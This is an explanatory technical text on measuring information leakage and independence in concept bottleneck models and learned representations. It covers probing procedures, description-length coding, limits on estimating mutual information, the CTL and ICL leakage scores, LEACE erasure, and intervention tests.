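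Simon and colleagues also argue that ordinary variational autoencoders disentangle factors partly because the noise in each code number is independent, which encourages the numbers to have orthogonal effects. When they allowed more complex noise but kept the pressure towards independent codes, the disentanglement score (out of 1) fell from 0.53 to 0.18 on one image dataset and from 0.19 to 0.10 on another, which suggests that independence was not enough. But the factors in both image datasets are independent, so the evidence about correlated factors comes only from simulations built to satisfy the theory.

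Bird concepts would often violate the orthogonality assumption. For example, "red breast" and "red underparts" change many of the same pixels in the same direction. The method also needs a model that generates the data, which an ordinary concept bottleneck model lacks.

### When marginal independence is the right aim

When the attribute and the label are independent, the minimum error under marginal independence is zero. For instance, a photograph's background may be unrelated to the species, or a study may have recruited equal shares of patients from every hospital. Simai and colleagues' guarantee that erasing a concept preserves everything else relies on the same kind of assumption.

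Changing the training data can sometimes create this situation. In the 80/20 example, drawing equal numbers of positive and negative inputs from each group makes the label independent of the group, so a marginal penalty no longer counts against a perfect score. But when the model is used on ordinary data, the correlation returns and the scores depend on the group again.

Conditional independence is too weak if the purpose is to hide the attribute. A perfect "red breast" score satisfies conditional independence but still lets an observer guess the species correctly 80% of the time. Preventing this means accepting the loss of accuracy, as does following a rule that requires equal rates of positive decisions in every group.

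The minimum error also counts disagreement with the recorded labels as a mistake. If past discrimination caused the difference between the groups' labels, some of those disagreements may be corrections. The data alone cannot show how many, so choosing marginal independence for this reason requires evidence of how people assigned the labels.

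## How can one check that independence was reached?

The usual check is to freeze the encoder and train new classifiers, called probes, to recover the unwanted information from its representations. If a probe succeeds on new data, the information is present. If every probe fails, the information may be absent or only hard to extract, and a finite sample is usually not enough to tell which. Testing whether the model uses the information that probes find requires an intervention.

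### Why a low training loss is weak evidence

Checking independence requires a test separate from the training loss, because a penalty can approach zero while the dependence remains, as it did in Elazar and Goldberg's tweet experiments. The discriminator may be weak or out of date, and an encoder can lower MMD or HSIC just by shrinking its embeddings.

### A test procedure

Suppose the aim is to find out whether a "red breast" representation contains information about the species beyond the concept itself.

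1. Freeze the encoder and save exactly what the label predictor receives.
2. Take photographs that played no part in training the encoder. Use some to train and tune the probes and the rest to test them.
3. Train several kinds of probe, such as logistic regression, a neural network, a kernel classifier and gradient-boosted decision trees.
4. For conditional independence, train and test the probes separately on birds with and without red breasts. For full independence, use all the birds together.
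5. Compare the best probe's accuracy with the rate from always guessing the most common species, and with its accuracy on an encoder trained without the penalty.
6. Repeat everything with several random seeds, retraining the encoder as well as the probes.

The first step matters most for concept embeddings. In *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB*, Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues (2026) trained a concept embedding model on the bird data, using each photograph's own concept annotations. Its species accuracy was 67.5%. A linear probe predicted the species with 52.2% accuracy from the concept probabilities that a user sees, and with 68.6% accuracy from the embeddings. Testing the probabilities alone would have missed much of the information. The embedding result also suggests that the probe was strong enough, although a nonlinear probe might have extracted more from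 the probabilities.

The check needs separate data because erasure can overfit. LEACE, the linear erasure method described earlier, guarantees that a linear probe learns nothing about the erased concept from the data used to fit LEACE. In *A framework for analyzing concept representations in neural models*, Naowarat, Tang and Goldwater (2026) fitted LEACE to recordings of 40 speakers and then probed recordings of 40 others. The probe still recovered substantial information about who was speaking. Hardly any of this information remained when they fitted LEACE to the recordings used to train the probe.

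The probe's accuracy can only be interpreted using the comparisons in step 5. An accuracy of 60% is no evidence of leakage if 60% of the birds belong to one species. If the two species are equally common and the probe reaches 65% on the untreated encoder, an accuracy of 60% means the penalty has removed only a third of the probe's advantage over guessing.

### How averages hide leakage

Suppose a representation completely reveals a balanced yes-or-no label for 1% of inputs and nothing for the rest. The mutual information is $0.01\times 1=0.01$ bits, and the best possible accuracy is

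$$0.01\times 1+0.99\times 0.5=50.5\% .$$

On 10,000 test inputs, random variation in accuracy is about half a percentage point, so an accuracy of 50.5% would look like chance. Yet anyone with the representation can read the labels of about 100 of those inputs with certainty, which exposes those patients' diagnoses if the label is a medical condition.

If the same 0.01 bits were spread evenly across inputs, the representation would allow every label to be guessed with 55.9% confidence. Accuracy would be higher, but nobody's label would be certain. Neither mutual information nor accuracy therefore measures how exposed the most exposed individual is.

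A simple remedy is to sort the test inputs by the probe's confidence and check its accuracy on the most confident 1%. In the first case, a good probe would get all 100 right, while guessing would get about 50. Reporting results for small groups separately also helps, since Elazar and Goldberg found that the tweets whose authors' race was easiest to recover contained unusually rare words. Both checks require enough exposed inputs for the probe to learn the pattern.

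### Description length

Accuracy also does not show how easily a probe can extract the information. Description length, by which FaRM and KRaM did better than LEOPARD, does. Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, compute it with an online method. A sender transmits the first $t_1$ labels, without any prediction, to a receiver who has the representations. Both sides then train the same probe on those labels, use its predictions to encode the next block, and retrain on everything sent so far. With $K$ possible labels and blocks ending at $t_1,\dots,t_S$, the total length is

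$$L=t_1\log_2 K-\sum_{i=1}^{S-1}\log_2 p_{\theta_i}\big(y_{t_i+1:t_{i+1}}\mid z_{t_i+1:t_{i+1}}\big),$$

where $\theta_i$ are the probe's parameters after training on the first $t_i$ labels.

Suppose a probe predicts the species of 1,000 birds from two equally common species, and eventually reaches 80% accuracy with the right confidence, so that each label then takes 0.722 bits on average. If the probe learns this from the first 100 birds, the code is $100+900\times0.722\approx750$ bits long. If it needs 500 birds, the code is about 861 bits long, although the final accuracy is the same. With an independent representation, no code can average less than 1,000 bits. The average saving per label cannot exceed the mutual information, so a code that is reliably shorter than 1,000 bits is evidence of dependence.

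*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) describes this as one of two standard methods. The other, variational coding, adds the bits needed to describe the probe's weights to the bits needed for the labels.

Voita and Titov compared real part-of-speech tags, such as "noun" and "verb", with tags they assigned at random to each distinct word. A probe on word vectors that ignore context predicted the random tags with 96.3% accuracy and the real ones with 93.7%. But the online code was 302 kilobits long for the random tags and 173 for the real ones, because the probe had to memorise the random tags word by word. The code was shorter for the real tags in all ten probe designs tested, while accuracy was higher for the random tags in eight.

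For a test of independence, however, high accuracy on random tags is the right result, because a word's vector identifies the word and therefore determines its random tag. The long code shows only that the tag is hard to extract. An encoder that stores the species in the third decimal of a score could have a code as long as that of an independent representation. Description length is therefore a useful addition to accuracy, but a long code does not establish independence.

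### What a sample can certify

McAllester and Stratos (2018), in *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information*, prove a limit on every method of estimating mutual information from samples. Suppose a method computes a lower bound from $N$ samples that is correct with at least 99% probability, whatever the distribution. Then for $N\ge 50$, with at least 96% probability, the bound it reports is at most

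$$2\ln N+5\ \text{nats}.$$

For the 11,788 bird photographs, the limit is about 34 bits. It hardly matters for information about the species, which cannot exceed 7.6 bits, but two large embeddings may share far more than 34 bits.

McAllester and Stratos also compared estimators on pairs of 128-dimensional normal vectors. When the true mutual information was 106.3 nats, the estimators based on lower bounds gave between 4.9 and 62.0, and one trained through JS gave 13.4. Subtracting one estimated entropy from another gave about 104. But the result of this subtraction is not guaranteed to be an upper or a lower bound, and for randomly paired news articles it was −2.4 bits, although mutual information cannot be negative.

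Showing independence requires an upper bound on mutual information, which is even harder to obtain. Because $I(Z;Y)=H(Y)-H(Y\mid Z)$, such a bound requires proof that no predictor using $Z$ can reduce uncertainty about the label below a certain level. McAllester and Stratos compare such bounds to proofs that no superintelligent predictor can exist.

Independence is hard to check from a sample, even when the label has only two values. Suppose every photograph has a different embedding, and a coin toss permanently assigns each possible embedding to one of two species. The embedding then determines the species, but a sample without repeated embeddings looks exactly as it would if embedding and species were independent. Ruling this out requires an assumption, for example that similar embeddings usually have similar labels. A representation with only a few possible values avoids the problem, because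 one can count how often each value occurs in each species.

Rare leaks are also easy to miss. McAllester and Stratos show that an event with probability $1/N$ or less has at least a one-in-four chance of never occurring among $N$ samples.

Conditional independence is harder to test when the conditioning variable is continuous. *The Hardness of Conditional Independence Testing and the Generalised Covariance Measure* (2018) proves that a test which keeps false alarms below a chosen rate for every conditionally independent distribution has no power to detect any particular dependence. The paper proposes predicting each of the two variables from the third and testing whether the prediction errors are correlated, which still requires assumptions about how well the predictions work. When the conditioning variable is a yes-or-no concept such as "red breast", one can test independence separately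 for each of its two values, which is not possible for a continuous concept such as tumour size.

### Leakage scores for concept models

Parisini and colleagues turn their definition of leakage into two scores. The concepts-task leakage (CTL) of concept $i$ is its excess information about the target label, as a share of the label's entropy:

$$\mathrm{CTL}_i=\frac{\max\{I(\hat C_i;Y)-I(C_i;Y),\;0\}}{H(Y)}.$$

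The interconcept leakage (ICL) of two concepts is the excess information that their representations share. With the normalised information $J(U,V)=I(U;V)/\sqrt{H(U)\,H(V)}$, it is

$$\mathrm{ICL}_{ij}=\max\{J(\hat C_i,\hat C_j)-J(C_i,C_j),\;0\}.$$

In the earlier example, red breasts occur in 80% of one species and 20% of another. A flawless score has a CTL of 0, while the leaky score that completely identifies the species has a CTL of $1-0.278=0.722$.

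Parisini and colleagues tested the scores on six synthetic datasets. Both were correctly close to zero for models that pass only binary concepts to a separately trained label predictor. An older measure, the Oracle Impurity Score, was clearly above zero for these models and varied widely when recomputed for the same model. Galliamov and colleagues used that older score to measure leakage, so their evidence of lower leakage is weaker than it appears.

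Across 60 or 70 models per dataset, CTL had a correlation of 0.54 to 0.84 with the accuracy that models lost to leakage when all their concepts were corrected. The range was 0.48 to 0.86 for ICL and 0.27 to 0.82 for the older score. Models with the same ordinary accuracy can still differ in how much they lose to leakage. Two models of coloured shapes predicted every concept and label correctly, but when given the true concepts, one scored 67 points lower than a label predictor trained on those concepts.

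A CTL of zero does not establish conditional independence. In the earlier example, the encoder that misreported breast colour to satisfy a marginal penalty has a CTL of zero, but its score leaks 0.118 bits about the species once the true concept is known. Averaging over concepts can also hide leakage. If one of 112 concepts identified the species completely and the others leaked nothing, the average CTL would be at most 0.009, so each concept's CTL is worth reporting.

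For embeddings, both scores rely on nearest-neighbour estimates, whose bias depends on the number of dimensions. Parisini and colleagues therefore compare embeddings only with each other, and do not subtract the information in a one-bit concept from the information in an embedding.

*Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* estimates the conditional quantity $I(Y;\hat C\mid C)$ instead. Like Oda's measure, the estimate is the difference between two classifiers' cross-entropy losses on test data, but the classifiers are first calibrated so that their confidence matches their accuracy. One classifier predicts the label from the true concepts, and the other from both the true and predicted concepts. The estimate can even be negative if the second classifier is weak.

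The validation used simulated data with 50 or 200 concepts and 30 levels of leakage. The estimate generally fell as leakage fell. Gradient-boosted trees gave the most consistent results, while random forests often produced negative values. In a preliminary test on jointly trained concept models, the estimate also fell as the concept loss received more weight. These tests support using the measure to rank models, but not treating its value as an exact number of bits.

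Every such score also depends on which concept labels are treated as true. The majority-vote labels for the bird data determine the species, so $I(Y;\hat C\mid C)$ is zero for every model when $C$ is taken from those labels. But Saralajew and colleagues found that these labels match the annotations of individual photographs only 82% of the time, and that the individual annotations allow 37.5% accuracy in predicting the species. Measured against the individual annotations, the same model could show a lot of leakage. Some of that leakage might be real evidence about the concepts, because each photograph had a single annotator and annotators made mistakes.

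### Containment and disentanglement

Some methods locate a concept in a subspace, a set of directions within a larger representation. Naowarat and colleagues test such a subspace with four probes. Two measure containment, meaning whether the concept is only in the subspace, and the other two measure disentanglement from a second concept.

| Measure | What the probe predicts | Part of the representation it receives | Ideal result |
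|---|---|---|---|
| Retention | The concept | The subspace | As accurate as with the whole representation |
| Leakage | The concept | Everything else | No better than the majority class |
| Purity | The second concept | The subspace | No better than the majority class |
| Interference | The second concept | Everything else | As accurate as with the whole representation |

In BERT's representations of online biographies, the directions used by a logistic regression retained all the linearly available information about gender. But a probe could still recover gender from the remaining directions, so they encoded it too. LEACE found a different subspace that retained the information equally well and left almost none of it in the remaining directions. Finding a subspace that predicts a concept is therefore no evidence that removing that subspace would remove the concept.

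Disentanglement can differ by direction. A probe could hardly predict 28 professions from the gender subspace, which had only one dimension, and removing that subspace did not make professions harder to predict. The profession subspace did contain some information about gender, and removing the version found by LEACE made gender harder to recover. The results can differ even though mutual information is symmetric, because the tests involve two different pairs of variables: the gender subspace with profession, and the profession subspace with gender.

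Part of this asymmetry may be unavoidable. If some professions employ mostly women, the true profession alone helps predict gender. The accuracy of that prediction would then be a fairer reference for purity than the majority-class rate.

The speech experiments also showed a conflict between the two properties. Giving the speaker subspace more dimensions, up to 700, improved containment for new speakers, but the subspace also revealed more about which sounds they were making. All these results come from linear probes, so they do not rule out nonlinear leakage.

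### Does the model use the information?

A probe can succeed on information that the model does not use. For example, a residual may contain a copy of a concept, but the label predictor may give that copy no weight. *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* (2022) adds that probes also pick up features correlated with a concept, so a probe's success does not show that the model represents the concept itself.

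Interventions directly test whether the model uses extra information in the concept representations. One can shuffle the "red breast" representations among red-breasted birds of all species and leave everything else unchanged. If the representations contain nothing beyond the concept, this cannot change the model's average accuracy. If the model relies on scores of 0.95 and 0.85 to tell two species apart, and both are equally common among these birds, accuracy falls to about 50%, because half of the birds receive the other species' score. A drop shows that extra information is present and that the label predictor uses it. If accuracy does not change, a probe may still find information that the model does not need. Zabounidis and colleagues' tests with random concepts and random residuals use the same logic.

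The more common intervention replaces predicted concepts with true ones. Parisini and colleagues summarise the result as

$$S_{\text{int}}=\mathrm{acc}_{\text{ref}}-\mathrm{acc}_{\text{true}},$$

where $\mathrm{acc}_{\text{true}}$ is the model's accuracy with all concepts corrected, and $\mathrm{acc}_{\text{ref}}$ is the accuracy of the same kind of label predictor trained on the true concepts. They regard a poor result as proof of leakage, but a good one as weak evidence against it. Concept embedding models can have an $S_{\text{int}}$ of zero despite severe leakage, because a corrected embedding still contains information about the label.

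Even if correcting a score lowers accuracy, this does not quite prove that the scores contain information beyond their concepts. Suppose the label is the majority of three independent concepts, each present half of the time. A model scores the first concept as 0.45 when absent and 0.55 when present, and the other two as 0 or 1. Its label predictor gives the first concept ten times as much weight to compensate. The model always predicts the right label, and no score contains anything beyond its concept. Correcting the first score to 0 or 1 makes that concept outweigh the other two, and accuracy drops to 75%. Exchanging scores between birds avoids this problem because it uses only values that the model produces.

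*Measuring What Matters* (Skirzyński, Cheon and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes correcting a concept from editing the input so that the concept changes. Editing the input tests whether a score depends on the right evidence. Saralajew and colleagues did this by blurring the part of the bird that a concept describes. In the concept embedding model, the concept's probability fell by only 0.034 on average, 0.017 more than when they blurred a random area, but the predicted species changed in 19.4% of cases. The model was using the blurred part to identify the bird, but the concept's probability hardly depended on it.

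Another model in the test computes each concept score from a small patch of the photograph. Its scores, which range from −1 to 1, fell by 0.437 on average when a part of the bird was blurred. The fall was 0.755 for heads but only 0.135 for other parts, because the model often used the head to predict concepts about the body, wings and tail. It could do so because the labels were majority votes for each species, so recognising the species from its head was enough to predict them.

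Blurring can also affect a prediction by making the photograph unusual, so the comparison with random areas is essential. Synthetic images allow cleaner edits. Skirzyński and colleagues generate pictures of robots from nine body parts and label them by a known rule, so a researcher can change one part, leave the others alone, and know the correct prediction.
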